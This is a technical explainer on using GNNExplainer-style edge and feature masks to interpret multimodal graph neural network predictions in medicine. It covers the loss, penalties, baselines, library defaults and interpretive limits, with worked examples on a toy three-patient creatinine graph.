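# Explaining multimodal graph neural network predictions with GNNExplainer-style masks: method, clinical reading and limits

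## Graph models of patients and explanation by masking

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that makes predictions by passing information along the links of a graph. In medicine, the graph often links patients with similar records, and the model might predict whether a patient in intensive care will die or whether a discharged patient will be readmitted within a month. Many of these models combine several kinds of data, called modalities, such as health records and chest X-rays.

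A graph model of patients outputs a number, such as a 40% risk of death, without an explanation. Mask-based methods try to recover some of the reasons for a prediction by hiding parts of the input and checking whether the number changes. The meaning of the resulting scores depends on what the links in the graph represent and what information passes along them.

### Message passing

*Graph AI in Medicine* (Johnson, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines a graph as a set of nodes and a set of edges, with optional features on both. An edge links two nodes. Node features are the numbers the model has about a node, such as a patient's age and lab results.

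Three patients, Ana, Ben and Carl, each have one feature, blood creatinine, which rises as the kidneys fail. Ana's is 1.0, Ben's is 2.0 and Carl's is 4.0. One edge joins Ana and Ben, and another joins Ben and Carl. In one round of message passing, each patient's new value is half the old value plus half the average of the neighbours' values. Ana's value becomes 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 2.0 = 1.5, and Carl's becomes 0.5 × 4.0 + 0.5 × 2.0 = 3.0. Ben's neighbours average 2.5, so his value becomes 0.5 × 2.0 + 0.5 × 2.5 = 2.25.

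After a second round, Ana's value becomes 1.875. Of that, 0.5 comes from Carl, even though no edge joins the two, because Carl's creatinine reached Ana through Ben. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, states the general rule that a network with L rounds (or layers) can use information from at most L links away, so a two-layer model's prediction for one patient cannot depend on a patient three links away.

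Real networks replace the halves with weights that they learn in training, and the single number with a list of dozens or hundreds. The skeleton stays the same. For a node *v* with neighbours *u*,

$$h_v' = \mathrm{UPDATE}\big(h_v,\ \mathrm{AGGREGATE}\{\mathrm{MSG}(h_u, h_v, e_{uv})\}\big)$$

Here $h_v$ is the node's current list of numbers and $e_{uv}$ holds any features of the edge. MSG computes one message per neighbour, AGGREGATE combines the messages, and UPDATE merges the result with the node's own numbers. AGGREGATE must give the same result whatever the order of the neighbours, so most networks use a sum, an average or a maximum. The graph attention network, a popular variant, computes a separate weight for each neighbour, so Carl could count for more than Ana in Ben's update. After the last round, a final layer either turns one node's numbers into a prediction for that node or pools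 all the nodes into one prediction for the whole graph.

### What an edge stands for

*Interpretable graph-based models on multimodal biomedical data integration* (Sadeghi, Hajati and colleagues, 2026) reviews 31 studies. Some represent each patient as one node in a large graph, while others represent each patient as an entire graph whose nodes are brain regions or genes. The phrase "an important edge" therefore means quite different things in the two kinds of study.

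| Nodes | What an edge records | What a high score on an edge means |
|---|---|---|
| Patients or hospital admissions | Two records resemble each other | This patient's prediction drew on the other patient's data |
| Regions of one brain | Activity rises and falls together, or nerve fibres connect the regions | The prediction depended on that connection |
| Cells in one tissue sample | Two cells lie side by side | The prediction depended on that contact |
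| Genes | Two genes switch on together, or their proteins interact | The prediction depended on that relationship |

The designer of a patient graph has to decide which patients count as similar. *HGASurv* (2026), a model of patient survival, computes similarity from clinical variables, keeps only a sparse set of links, and uses image and gene data as node features. Bahi points out that there is no obviously correct way to define patient similarity, and that a different definition yields a different graph and a different result. A high score on the edge between Ana and Ben therefore means that, given these links, Ben's data moved Ana's prediction. It is not evidence that the two share a disease mechanism, and the edge might not exist under another similarity rule.

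Edges within one patient's graph are usually closer to physical facts, though in brain graphs the analyst still chooses the threshold above which a correlation counts as an edge, and Bahi warns that this choice measurably changes the result. Tissue graphs are more concrete. In *SpaCEy links spatial tissue patterns to clinical outcomes*, Rifaioglu, Ervin and colleagues (2026) built a graph from each lung cancer sample in a cohort of 416 patients. The nodes are cells, the features are protein levels, and a geometric rule joins each cell to its nearest neighbours. An important edge in such a graph connects two particular cells that a biologist can examine.

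Even then, the finding needs a comparison. Among patients whose cancer did not progress, 49.9% of the killer T cells that the explanation marked as important touched a cancer cell, compared with 46.8% of all killer T cells in the same group. Rifaioglu and colleagues describe the difference as modest, but the first figure alone could be misread as a sign of immune cells attacking a tumour. They also note that their scores have no sign, so a high score marks a cell or edge as influential without showing whether it raised or lowered the predicted risk.

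Some models mix the levels. *ClinGRAD* (Hassan, Salem and colleagues) puts patients, 75 genes and 32 brain regions into a single graph for diagnosing dementia. An edge between a patient and a gene carries only that patient's measurement, so a high score on it is more like a sign of an important feature than of an important relationship. *MAPI-GNN* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2026) builds several graphs within each patient and then a graph connecting the patients. Readers of explanations from such models have to check the type of each edge before interpreting its score.

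### Joining several kinds of data

Early fusion joins the modalities into one list of features before a single model processes them. Each node in the three-patient graph would then carry the patient's creatinine and some numbers summarising an X-ray. Late fusion sends each modality through its own subnetwork and joins the results just before the prediction. *Multimodal spatiotemporal graph neural networks for improved prediction* (Tang, Tariq and colleagues, 2022) uses late fusion to predict hospital readmission.

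Papers name fusion designs inconsistently, so the same model can be "late" in one and "intermediate" in another. *Beyond images*, a study of chest X-ray reports, uses "late fusion" in the sense just given. *Fusion of medical imaging and electronic health records using deep learning* reserves the term for models that combine finished predictions. *Multimodal graph neural networks in healthcare* (2026), a review of 85 studies, does the same and uses "intermediate fusion" for models in which separate encoders feed into a shared later stage, which it found to be the most common design. The important question for explanation is whether each modality has its own subnetwork, because a mask can then act on each one separately.

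Most of these papers measure accuracy with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to a randomly chosen one who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.0. Suppose two patients died, with predicted risks of 0.9 and 0.4, and three survived, with risks of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each patient who died with each survivor gives six pairs. The model ranks five of them correctly, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

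The curve plots the share of true cases that the model flags (its sensitivity) against the share of other patients that it flags by mistake (one minus its specificity) at every alarm threshold. Tang and colleagues' model has an AUROC of 0.79. At the threshold where it flagged 80% of readmissions in their own hospital data, it also flagged 40% of the patients who were not readmitted.

*GLR-MM* (Sharma, Maheshwari and Manali, 2026) predicted death in hospital from the first 24 hours of 9,620 intensive-care stays, 1,002 of which ended in death. The model takes in X-rays, clinical notes, lab results, diagnoses and vital signs, and links each patient to the ten most similar ones. Its AUROC ranged from 0.854 to 0.876, depending on how much of the data was missing. However, AUROC can make a model look better than it is when the outcome is rare. In one version of the model, hiding half the modalities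 at test time lowered AUROC by only 0.007, but it lowered the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects how many of the flagged patients died, by 0.056.

Choi, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *M2G-LLM*, combined a patient graph with a large language model and then trained a version without the graph. AUROC fell from 0.702 to 0.685 for death within a year and from 0.548 to 0.527 for readmission. These small gaps are useful to know before explaining the edges. If the graph adds little overall, a list of important neighbours is probably not the main explanation for the model's predictions. The comparison doesn't prove this, since a retrained model can compensate by relying more on other inputs, and a single prediction may still depend on one neighbour. AUROC also can't show how much the full model relies on the graph, because two models can reach the same score using different evidence.

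### Hiding part of the input

An analyst produces a post-hoc explanation after training, without changing the model. The alternative is to build some transparency into the model from the start. Attention weights are the usual example, and Bahi calls them "a first, if unreliable, handle on interpretability". *Explainable temporal graph-based CNNs for predicting hip replacement risk using EHR data* lists perturbation as one of several families of post-hoc methods. Perturbation means changing the input and observing the effect on the output.

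Masking is a form of perturbation with adjustable strength. An edge mask assigns each link a number between 0 and 1 that scales the information passing along it. A feature mask does the same for input features. A soft mask can take any value in that range, while a hard mask keeps or removes each item entirely.

In the three-patient example, a model that flags anyone whose value exceeds 1.2 after one round flags all three patients. Ana's value of 1.5 is the sum of 0.5 from Ana's own creatinine and 1.0 from Ben's. Setting the mask on their link to 0 lowers Ana's value to 0.5, which removes the flag. Carl's value of 3.0 is the sum of 2.0 from Carl's own creatinine and 1.0 from Ben's, so Carl is still flagged at 2.0 when the link to Ben is masked. The model flags both Ana and Carl, but only Ana's flag depends on another patient.

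With two links, it is easy to try every combination of keeping or cutting them by hand. If each patient has ten neighbours, two rounds of message passing can bring in up to 100 other patients, and 100 links have about 10³⁰ combinations. GNNExplainer avoids trying them all by learning a soft mask through optimisation.

A mask hides a feature by replacing it with a baseline value, and the choice of baseline can change the result for the same model and patient. Suppose an analyst hides Ana's own creatinine to test whether the link to Ben is enough to keep Ana's flag. With a baseline of zero, Ana's value comes out at 1.0 and the flag disappears. With the average of the three patients (2.33) as the baseline, it comes out at about 2.17 and the flag stays.

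### Judging an explanation

Evidence is sufficient if it alone preserves the prediction. Carl's own creatinine is sufficient for Carl's flag. For models that output a risk instead of a yes or no, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a measure that DeYoung and colleagues introduced for text. The measure is the score on the full input minus the score on the selected evidence alone, and smaller is better. If the full record gives a risk of 0.80 and the selected evidence gives 0.74, the difference is 0.06.

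Evidence is necessary if removing it changes the prediction. The link to Ben is necessary for Ana's flag, but no single piece of evidence is necessary for Ben's. His score of 2.25 is the sum of 1.0 from his own creatinine, 0.25 from Ana and 1.0 from Carl. With zero as the baseline, any two of these are sufficient to clear the threshold, but no single one is. Such redundancy is probably common in medical data, since a failing kidney affects several lab values at once.

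Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model used. An explanation that credited Ana's flag to her own creatinine alone would be unfaithful, because that creatinine contributes only 0.5. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) counts an explanation as faithful when it is both sufficient and necessary, and scores it by the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays low if either part is low. An explanation with 0.9 for sufficiency and 0.1 for necessity gets 0.18. This standard is hard to meet for a patient like Ben, because the model has more evidence than it needs.

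Plausibility is how well an explanation agrees with what a human expert expects. A kidney specialist would expect Ana's risk to depend mainly on her own blood test, so the unfaithful explanation is more plausible. The faithful explanation, that most of the value came from another patient's blood, looks like a mistake. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) uses this distinction from Jacovi and Goldberg, who argued in 2020 that an explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. A clinician's approval is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is faithful.

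Stability is agreement between explanations of the same prediction across repeated runs or small changes to the input. Suppose one run on Ben returns his own creatinine and the link to Carl, and the next returns the links to Ana and Carl. The explanation is unstable, even though both versions are sufficient. A doctor who saw only the first could not tell that the second existed.

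## How GNNExplainer learns edge and feature masks

GNNExplainer takes a trained model and one of its predictions, and learns masks that score each link and feature behind that prediction. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019) presented it in *GNNExplainer* as the first general way to explain any GNN, and many later methods build on it. The analyst has to learn new masks for every prediction.

### The computation graph

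Because each layer reaches only one link further, most of a large patient graph is irrelevant to any one prediction. Ying and colleagues call the part within reach the computation graph, $G_c$, and write $X_c$ for the features of its nodes. Given the trained model, $G_c$ and $X_c$ fully determine the prediction, so the explanation needs nothing else. In a one-layer model, Ana's computation graph contains Ana, Ben and the link between them, and a second layer would add Carl.

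This limits the number of links the mask has to cover. In the paper's experiments, the computation graphs had fewer than 100 nodes. But when the prediction is about a whole graph, such as one representing a patient's brain or tissue sample, the mask has to cover every link in that graph.

An explanation is then a small subgraph $G_S$ of the computation graph, together with a small subset of the features, $X_S$.

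### From mutual information to entropy

To choose among subgraphs, Ying and colleagues maximise what they call the mutual information between the prediction $Y$ and the explanation:

$$\max_{G_S}\ MI(Y,(G_S,X_S)) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G=G_S,\ X=X_S)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of how uncertain a prediction is. For two outcomes with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, it equals $-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and peaks at 0.69 when $p$ is 0.5.

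The first term, $H(Y)$, depends on the trained model and not on the choice of subgraph, so it is constant. Maximizing the difference therefore means minimizing the second term, the conditional entropy. Li and Saúde (2020), in *Explain Graph Neural Networks to Understand Weighted Graph Features in Node Classification*, write the first term as the entropy of the prediction on the full input, which makes it easier to see why no subgraph can change it.

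The name "mutual information" is slightly loose, because the second term is the entropy at one particular subgraph, while the textbook definition averages over every possible $G_S$. Textbook mutual information can never be negative, but under Li and Saúde's version of the formula, the difference is negative whenever the model's prediction is less certain on the subgraph than on the full input.

A more practical problem is that a mask can make the model confident in a different prediction from the original. Suppose the three-patient model turns each value into a risk with the sigmoid function, $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. If the risk is $\sigma(4\times(\text{value}-1.2))$, it crosses 50% at the old threshold of 1.2. Ana's value of 1.5 gives a risk of 77%, with an entropy of 0.54. Removing the link to Ben lowers her value to 0.5, her risk to 6% and the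 entropy to 0.22.

Minimising the entropy would therefore cut the link and explain Ana's flag with a graph on which the model confidently does not flag her. It maximises the probability of the original prediction only among subgraphs that don't flip that prediction, so Ying and colleagues' statement that it does so in effect doesn't hold here. The loss they use in practice avoids this problem.

### Soft links and the Jensen step

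To avoid trying every subgraph, GNNExplainer gives each link a soft score instead of a yes-or-no choice. Ying and colleagues interpret that score as the probability that the link is present, and treat each link as a separate coin flip. (The technical name is a mean-field approximation.) The objective becomes the average entropy over all the random subgraphs that the coins could produce:

$$\min_{\mathcal G}\ \mathbb E_{G_S\sim\mathcal G}\ H(Y\mid G=G_S,\ X=X_S)$$

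Estimating this average would mean running the model on many random subgraphs. The paper's shortcut is to run it once, on the average graph, where each link carries its probability as a strength:

$$\min_{\mathcal G}\ H(Y\mid G=\mathbb E_{\mathcal G}[G_S],\ X=X_S)$$

Jensen's inequality connects these two formulas. For a convex function $f$, one that curves upward like a bowl, $f(\mathbb E[x])\le \mathbb E[f(x)]$. Ying and colleagues assume convexity to apply it, but state that this assumption does not hold for neural networks.

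The direction of the bound also looks wrong. The paper calls the one-run formula an upper bound on the average, but for a convex function Jensen's inequality makes it a lower bound, and lowering it doesn't force the average down. The function would have to be concave for the formula to be an upper bound.

Ana's single link is enough to show that the entropy is not convex in link strength. If the link is present half the time, the average entropy is halfway between 0.54 and 0.22, or 0.38. If the link is always present at half strength, Ana's value is 1.0, the risk is 31% and the entropy is 0.62. If the function were convex, the entropy at half strength would be at most 0.38.

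Ying and colleagues defend the shortcut because they found in experiments that, with suitable penalties, it often leads to good explanations. That is a fair reason to use the method, but interpreting the mask as probabilities still has little support, because the step that connects the probabilities to the link strengths fails.

### The loss that the code minimises

For a user who wants to know why the model predicted a certain class, Ying and colleagues swap the entropy for a cross-entropy loss. The explainer keeps a raw number $M$ for each link, which can take any value, and passes it through the sigmoid to get the link's score. With $A_c$ for the links of the computation graph, $\odot$ for multiplication entry by entry and $\hat y$ for the predicted class, the loss is

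$$\min_M\ -\log P_\Phi\big(Y=\hat y \mid G=A_c\odot\sigma(M),\ X=X_c\big)$$

The loss is small when the model still gives a high probability to the class it originally predicted. For Ana, it is 0.26 with the link and 2.86 without it, so minimizing the loss now correctly keeps the link.

Two features of this loss matter for clinical use. First, it keeps falling until the probability reaches 1, so the target is the highest probability that any mask can produce, not Ana's original 77%. A mask meant to preserve a predicted risk of 60% can therefore exaggerate it, lowering the loss by hiding the patient's reassuring lab results and leaving evidence that gives 95% on its own.

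The other is that the loss uses the predicted class and discards the predicted risk. In PyTorch Geometric, a popular open-source library for GNNs, classification explanations use the predicted class label as their target, according to the *torch_geometric.explain* documentation. With the usual 50% cutoff, a patient with a 40% risk of death belongs to the class "survives", so the mask will highlight evidence for survival and won't show a doctor why the risk was as high as 40%. The regression mode in the library's shared explainer code, *base.py*, avoids this. Its loss is the squared difference between the masked output and the original number, so a mask is penalized whether it raises or lowers the prediction.

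An analyst can also set the true outcome as the target by choosing the library's "phenomenon" option instead of "model". The two options differ only when the model was wrong. For a patient who died despite a prediction of survival, an analyst would use "model" to look for what led to the mistaken prediction and "phenomenon" to look for whatever in the record pointed toward death.

### Penalties and the final cut

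Nothing so far favours a short explanation. Ying and colleagues therefore add a size penalty, which grows with the sum of the scores, and an entropy penalty, which is largest when a score is 0.5 and vanishes at 0 and 1. This second use of entropy concerns each score separately and has nothing to do with how sure the model is. With $m_e$ for the score of link $e$, $s_j$ for the score of feature $j$, and $h(\cdot)$ for the entropy of a single score, the source code of PyTorch Geometric minimises

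$$-\log P(\hat y) + 0.005\sum_e m_e + \operatorname{mean}_e h(m_e) + \operatorname{mean}_j s_j + 0.1\operatorname{mean}_j h(s_j)$$

Spinelli, Scardapane and Uncini (2021), in *A Meta-Learning Approach for Training Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, describe the two penalties in the same way and say they are part of the reason the method tends to produce small, connected explanations.

The link-size penalty is a sum while the link-entropy penalty is an average, so their balance depends on the number of links. If every link has a mask value of 0.5, going from 100 links to 1,000 raises the size penalty from 0.25 to 2.5, while the entropy penalty stays at 0.69. A setting that works for patients with three neighbours can therefore leave no links in the explanation for patients with thirty. The library's documentation recommends adjusting the size coefficient to the average number of neighbours.

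The penalties can also promote a link that hardly matters. Differentiating the two link penalties with respect to a link's raw value $w$, in a computation graph with $|E|$ links, gives

$$\sigma(w)\,(1-\sigma(w))\,\Big(0.005-\frac{w}{|E|}\Big)$$

When this slope is positive, the penalties push the link's value down, and when it is negative they push it up. With ten links, the slope changes sign at a raw value of 0.05. The starting values are random numbers around 0, so a nearly irrelevant link can start above 0.05 and will then tend to drift upward.

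After training, Ying and colleagues turn the soft scores into a list by finding the highest threshold that leaves an explanation of at least a chosen size, which they set to 10 for their real-world data. They then keep the connected part that contains the explained node. They expect explanations to be connected anyway, since a message can't reach the node along a broken path. Li and Saúde disagree, arguing that the top-scoring links may not connect to the explained node at all, and they add a penalty to make sure that at least one link into it survives.

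PyTorch Geometric applies no cut unless the analyst asks for one. It offers three:

- "hard" sets every score below a chosen value to 0 and the rest to 1
- "topk" keeps the *k* highest scores as they are and sets the others to 0
- "topk_hard" does the same but sets the survivors to 1

Unless a cut is applied, the library's function for extracting the explanation subgraph removes only links and nodes with a score of exactly 0, which can leave nearly the whole computation graph. Applying a cut leaves a graph that the optimiser never tested. In *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021) found that the predicted class changed after the cut for 19% of GNNExplainer's explanations on one synthetic dataset.

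### Feature masks and the baseline value

The obvious way to hide a feature is to multiply it by its score, so that a score of 0 turns it into 0. Ying and colleagues point out that this can miss features that matter to the prediction but have values close to zero, because multiplying them changes very little. Their formula moves each feature toward a baseline value, $Z$:

$$X = Z + (X_S - Z)\odot F$$

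Here $X_S$ holds the patient's actual values and $F$ is the feature mask. A score of 1 leaves the feature unchanged, a score of 0 replaces it with $Z$, and a score in between blends the two. Ying and colleagues sample $Z$ from the feature's values in the data.

If a patient's blood sodium is 128 mmol/L, which is low, and the baseline is a normal value of 139, a mask of 0.5 gives 139 + (128 − 139) × 0.5 = 133.5, a slightly low value that plenty of patients have. With a baseline of zero, the same mask gives 64, a value that no patient has and that is far from anything in the training data. The model's output at 64 is therefore not evidence about how it uses sodium in real patients. If the predicted risk changes sharply at 64, the optimiser will keep the sodium score high to avoid that change, and sodium will look important even if the model's predictions barely differ between 128 and 139.

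PyTorch Geometric uses zero. Its code multiplies the features by the sigmoid of the raw mask, which is the paper's formula with $Z=0$.

This is less of a problem when features are standardised before training, as many analysts do, by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose the average sodium is 139 and the standard deviation is 4. The patient's 128 becomes −2.75, and a mask of 0.5 turns it into −1.375, which converts back to 133.5. Zero is the average on the standardised scale, so multiplying by the mask moves the value towards the average. Anyone who reads a feature mask needs to know whether the features were standardised, because the same code gives 133.5 if they were and 64 if they weren't.

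Even after standardising, a feature value that already equals its baseline can't change when the mask hides it, so its gradient is zero and PyTorch Geometric sets its score to exactly 0. This affects missing lab results that the analyst has filled in with the average, and absent diagnosis codes if the analyst left the codes as 0 or 1. For example, a model might predict a low risk largely because a patient has no history of heart failure. If each patient has a separate feature mask, that absence can never score above 0, because it is recorded as a 0.

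Sampling the baseline from real data also has drawbacks. Li and Saúde, who draw $Z$ from a normal distribution fitted to each feature, warn that a single draw before optimisation can make the mask unstable. If a patient's sodium is 128 and the draw is also 128, hiding the feature changes nothing and its score is uninformative, whereas a draw of 145 changes the value a lot. Averaging over many draws would reduce this instability, but each draw requires a new optimisation, which Li and Saúde consider too slow. Drawing each feature separately can also pair values that rarely occur together, such as a normal creatinine with a very high urea, since both usually rise as the kidneys fail.

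A feature mask can be shared across nodes or separate for each node. In the paper, GNNExplainer learns one score per feature and shares it across all the nodes in the explanation. In the three-patient graph, a shared creatinine score would scale Ana's and Ben's values together, so a high score could not show whose creatinine mattered. PyTorch Geometric calls this option "common_attributes", and offers "attributes" for a separate score for every feature of every node. Separate scores can distinguish Ana's creatinine from Ben's, but 100 patients with 50 features each would need 5,000 scores.

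### The algorithm

The procedure below follows the commonly used code, with the baseline written out. Adam is a standard optimiser that adjusts the step size for each raw value separately.

```
Input: trained model f with frozen weights, patient v,
       features X, links E, baseline Z, steps T, step size r

y ← class that f predicts for v on the full input
M ← random numbers near 0, one per link
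F ← random numbers near 0, one per feature (shared or per node)

repeat T times:
    m ← sigmoid(M)                      # link scores
    s ← sigmoid(F)                      # feature scores
    X' ← Z + (X − Z) * s                # fade features toward Z
    p ← output of f for v, given X' and messages scaled by m
    loss ← −log p[y]
           + 0.005 * sum(m) + 1.0 * mean(entropy(m))
           + 1.0 * mean(s)  + 0.1 * mean(entropy(s))
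    M, F ← Adam step of size r that lowers the loss

m, s ← sigmoid(M), sigmoid(F)
set to 0 every score whose gradient was exactly 0 in the first step
optional: apply a threshold or keep the top k
return m, s
```

The code leaves out the penalties in the first step because that step identifies which edges and features affect the prediction at all.

The published method and the common code differ in several places:

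| Setting | Ying and colleagues | PyTorch Geometric |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 100 to 300 | 100 |
| Step size | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Link-size penalty | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Link-entropy penalty | Present, weight not given | 1.0 |
| Graph Laplacian penalty | 0.5 | None |
| Feature penalties | 0.1 | 1.0 for size, 0.1 for entropy |
| Feature baseline | Sampled from the data | Zero |
| Final cut | Threshold search | None by default |

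The graph Laplacian is a matrix that records which nodes share a link. The penalty weights in the right-hand column come from source code from April 2024. PyTorch Geometric's documentation for version 2.7.0, *torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.GNNExplainer*, still lists 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 as the default. The library's tutorial, *Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, uses 200 steps in its example, so copying the tutorial gives different scores from using the defaults.

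Implementations also vary across libraries. DGL's *HeteroGNNExplainer* has the same step count, step size and penalty weights, but DIG sums the feature scores in the size penalty where PyTorch Geometric averages them. With 50 features and the same coefficient, DIG's penalty is 50 times as strong. A paper that reports masks should give the library, version and settings, because naming GNNExplainer alone does not fully describe the method.

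Even the settings in a script may not be the ones that ran. In May 2025, the PyTorch Geometric project accepted a fix from a contributor, jeffguy (2025), for a bug that made explainers share penalty settings. Creating a second explainer with new settings silently changed the first one's settings. Anyone who compared penalty weights side by side in one session before the fix may have run both explainers with the same weights.

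### Why most scores stay near the middle

With the default settings, nearly all the scores end up between 0.27 and 0.73, apart from the entries that the code sets to exactly 0. The raw values start near 0, where the sigmoid gives 0.5. Each Adam step changes a raw value by at most about 0.01, so 100 steps can move it to about −1 or 1, where the sigmoid gives 0.27 or 0.73.

Ana's link to Ben shows the effect. It is the only link in the computation graph, and the flag disappears without it, so its best possible score is close to 1. The score starts from a raw value of 0 and reaches about 0.72 after the default 100 steps, when it is still rising. At that strength, Ana's value is 1.22 and the risk is 52%, well short of the original 77%.

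With 200 steps, as in the tutorial, the range widens to between 0.12 and 0.88. At the paper's step size of 0.001, scores would stay between 0.43 and 0.57 even after 300 steps if the raw values started near 0. A link that scores 0.73 after 100 steps could score 0.88 after 200 with the same model and patient data. So a score of 0.73 doesn't mean that the link has a 73% chance of mattering or that it accounts for 73% of the prediction. Under the default settings, a threshold of 0.8 could leave the explanation empty.

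The limits are approximate, partly because the raw values start at random. PyTorch Geometric draws them with a standard deviation of 0.1 for features and $\sqrt{2/N}$ for links, where $N$ is the number of nodes in the graph it receives. For a graph of 5,000 patients, the standard deviation for links is 0.02, which is negligible. For a cut-out of eight patients it is 0.5, and a link whose raw value starts at 0.5 can reach a mask value of 0.82.

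Comparing scores within a single run can also be misleading. The Adam optimizer divides each gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size, so a weak but steady influence moves a raw value about as fast as a strong one. For example, Carl contributes four times as much to Ben's value as Ana does, but if the analyst learns only an edge mask for Ben's flag and starts both raw values at 0, both links score roughly 0.75 after 100 default steps.

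A score above or below 0.5 shows which way the optimiser moved that link or feature, at least when the starting value was close to 0. This helps with sorting, but most readers of a bar chart will assume the score shows much more.

### The missing sign

Like the scores in the lung cancer study, GNNExplainer's scores have no sign, as Hieu points out in *Explainable Fraud Detection with GNNExplainer and Shapley Values* (2023). The mask records only how much of an item to keep, so it can't show whether the item counts for or against the prediction.

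The cross-entropy loss gives a little information about whether a link supports or opposes the prediction. A link that lowers the probability of the predicted class increases the loss, so the optimiser reduces that link's score, and high scores tend to mark support for the predicted class. But a low score can mean either that a link opposes the prediction or that it has little effect. Suppose the model predicts that a patient will die, one link lowers the predicted risk from 80% to 65%, and another has almost no effect. The loss pushes the first link's score down, and the size penalty pushes the second's down. Both can finish near 0.27, so a doctor can't tell from the scores that one of the links lowered the predicted risk.

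Feature scores also don't show the direction of an effect, so a high score for sodium could mean that either low or high sodium raises the risk. A clinician will probably assume a direction from medical knowledge, which is a problem if the model has learned the opposite. When the predicted class is survival, a high score tends to mark evidence for survival, even if the chart is titled "risk factors".

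The simplest remedy is to replace the item with its baseline and record whether the risk rises or falls. Hieu adds Shapley values, which average an item's effect on the output over many combinations of the other items and keep the sign of that effect.

### Sufficient evidence and counterfactuals

Ying and colleagues also write that a node is a good counterfactual explanation if removing it strongly lowers the probability of the prediction. In explainability research, this is a claim that the node is necessary for the prediction.

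The loss measures whether the explanation is sufficient for the prediction. At every step, the code runs the model on what the mask keeps and checks whether the predicted class is still likely. It never runs the model on what is left after removing the explanation, so an explanation can have a low loss even if the model would make the same prediction without it.

When evidence is redundant, the mask scores alone do not show which links are necessary for a prediction. Ben would still be flagged if either one of his links were cut, yet both score about 0.75. That is slightly higher than the score of about 0.72 for Ana's link to Ben, which is necessary for her flag.

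## Setting up masks for a model with several inputs

A model that combines health records and X-rays has two tables of features, and some models also have several sets of links. GNNExplainer doesn't specify how many masks such a model needs or what each should cover, so the analyst has to choose. This choice can change which inputs look important, even for the same model and patient.

### The joint loss

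Suppose there are $K$ modalities. Modality $k$ has features $X^{(k)}$, baseline values $Z^{(k)}$ and a feature mask with scores $s^{(k)}$. The graph has $R$ sets of links, each with an edge mask $m^{(r)}$. Every modality fades toward its own baseline,

$$X'^{(k)} = Z^{(k)} + \big(X^{(k)}-Z^{(k)}\big)\odot s^{(k)}$$

and the explainer learns all the masks together by minimising

$$-\log P_\Phi\big(\hat y \mid X'^{(1)},\dots,X'^{(K)},m^{(1)},\dots,m^{(R)}\big)+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(\beta_k\operatorname{mean}_j s^{(k)}_j+\beta'_k\operatorname{mean}_j h(s^{(k)}_j)\Big)+\sum_{r=1}^{R}\Big(\alpha_r\sum_e m^{(r)}_e+\alpha'_r\operatorname{mean}_e h(m^{(r)}_e)\Big)$$

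The first term appears only once because the model makes one prediction from all the masked inputs. Each mask has its own penalties, and the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can differ between masks.

DGL's *HeteroGNNExplainer* minimises this loss for graphs with several types of node or link. It uses one feature mask per node type and one edge mask per link type, with the same penalty weights for every mask and a baseline of zero. PyTorch Geometric 2.7.0 also accepts such graphs, but an earlier version, shown in *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.gnn_explainer*, rejects them with an error.

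Neither tool works directly with a late-fusion model, because both take one table of features per node type and here each patient has two. Both also pass any extra inputs to the model unmasked. If an analyst supplies the X-rays as an extra input, they will stay fully present throughout the explanation, and the tool will give no warning.

Leaving one modality unmasked can be misleading. Suppose a model starts from a total of −2, and the records and the X-ray each add 3. With both, the total is 4, which the sigmoid turns into a risk of 98%. With only one, the total is 1 and the risk is 73%. With neither, the risk is 12%. Suppose also that the size penalty adds 1 to the loss for each whole modality the mask keeps.

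If the analyst masks only the X-ray, hiding it raises the prediction loss by 0.30 but lowers the penalty by 1, so the X-ray looks unimportant. Masking only the records gives the same result. Together, the two explanations suggest that the model used neither input.

The joint loss avoids this. It is 2.13 with both modalities hidden, 2.02 with both kept and 1.31 with one kept, so minimizing it keeps some evidence. But keeping half of each modality also gives 1.31, ignoring the small entropy penalty. Random starting values or a slight difference in the penalties can therefore determine which modality the explanation shows.

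### One feature mask or several

Tang and colleagues' readmission model has one feature mask per modality and a single edge mask. It uses 415 record features for each day in hospital. The X-ray features come from DenseNet121, an image network that normally outputs 1,024 numbers.

A single mask over all 1,439 features could hold the same scores as two separate masks, so the reasons for using two are mostly practical. Each can have its own penalty weights and its own baseline, such as the average for lab results and another patient's scan for X-rays. One of the two could also hold a score for each day while the other doesn't. A single mask is the natural choice for early fusion, where the features are already in one table, and it applies the same penalty to every feature.

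Giving each whole modality a single score takes the least computation. Two modalities have only four combinations of keeping and hiding, so an analyst can run the model on all four instead of optimising a mask, then use Shapley values to divide the credit between the modalities.

*MOTGNN* (2025), a disease classifier with a separate graph for each of three kinds of molecular data, compares modalities without masks. It adds up the absolute weights that connect each graph's output to the final network, then converts the three totals into shares that sum to one. The shares are the same for every patient, so they can't explain an individual prediction. They also depend on the scale of each graph's outputs. Doubling one graph's outputs and halving the weights applied to them would halve that graph's total without changing any prediction.

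### How a penalty can favour one modality

DGL and PyTorch Geometric average the feature scores in the size penalty. With $d$ features in a mask and a weight of 1, raising one score from 0 to 1 adds $1/d$ to the loss. That is 1/415 for a record feature and 1/1,024 for an image feature, so the penalty on each image feature is about 2.5 times weaker. The entropy penalty on each image feature is weaker by the same factor.

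| Size penalty, with a weight of 1 | Cost of one record feature | Cost of one image feature | Cost of all records | Cost of all image features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged within each mask | 0.0024 | 0.00098 | 1 | 1 |
| Averaged over one joint mask | 0.00069 | 0.00069 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Summed | 1 | 1 | 415 | 1,024 |

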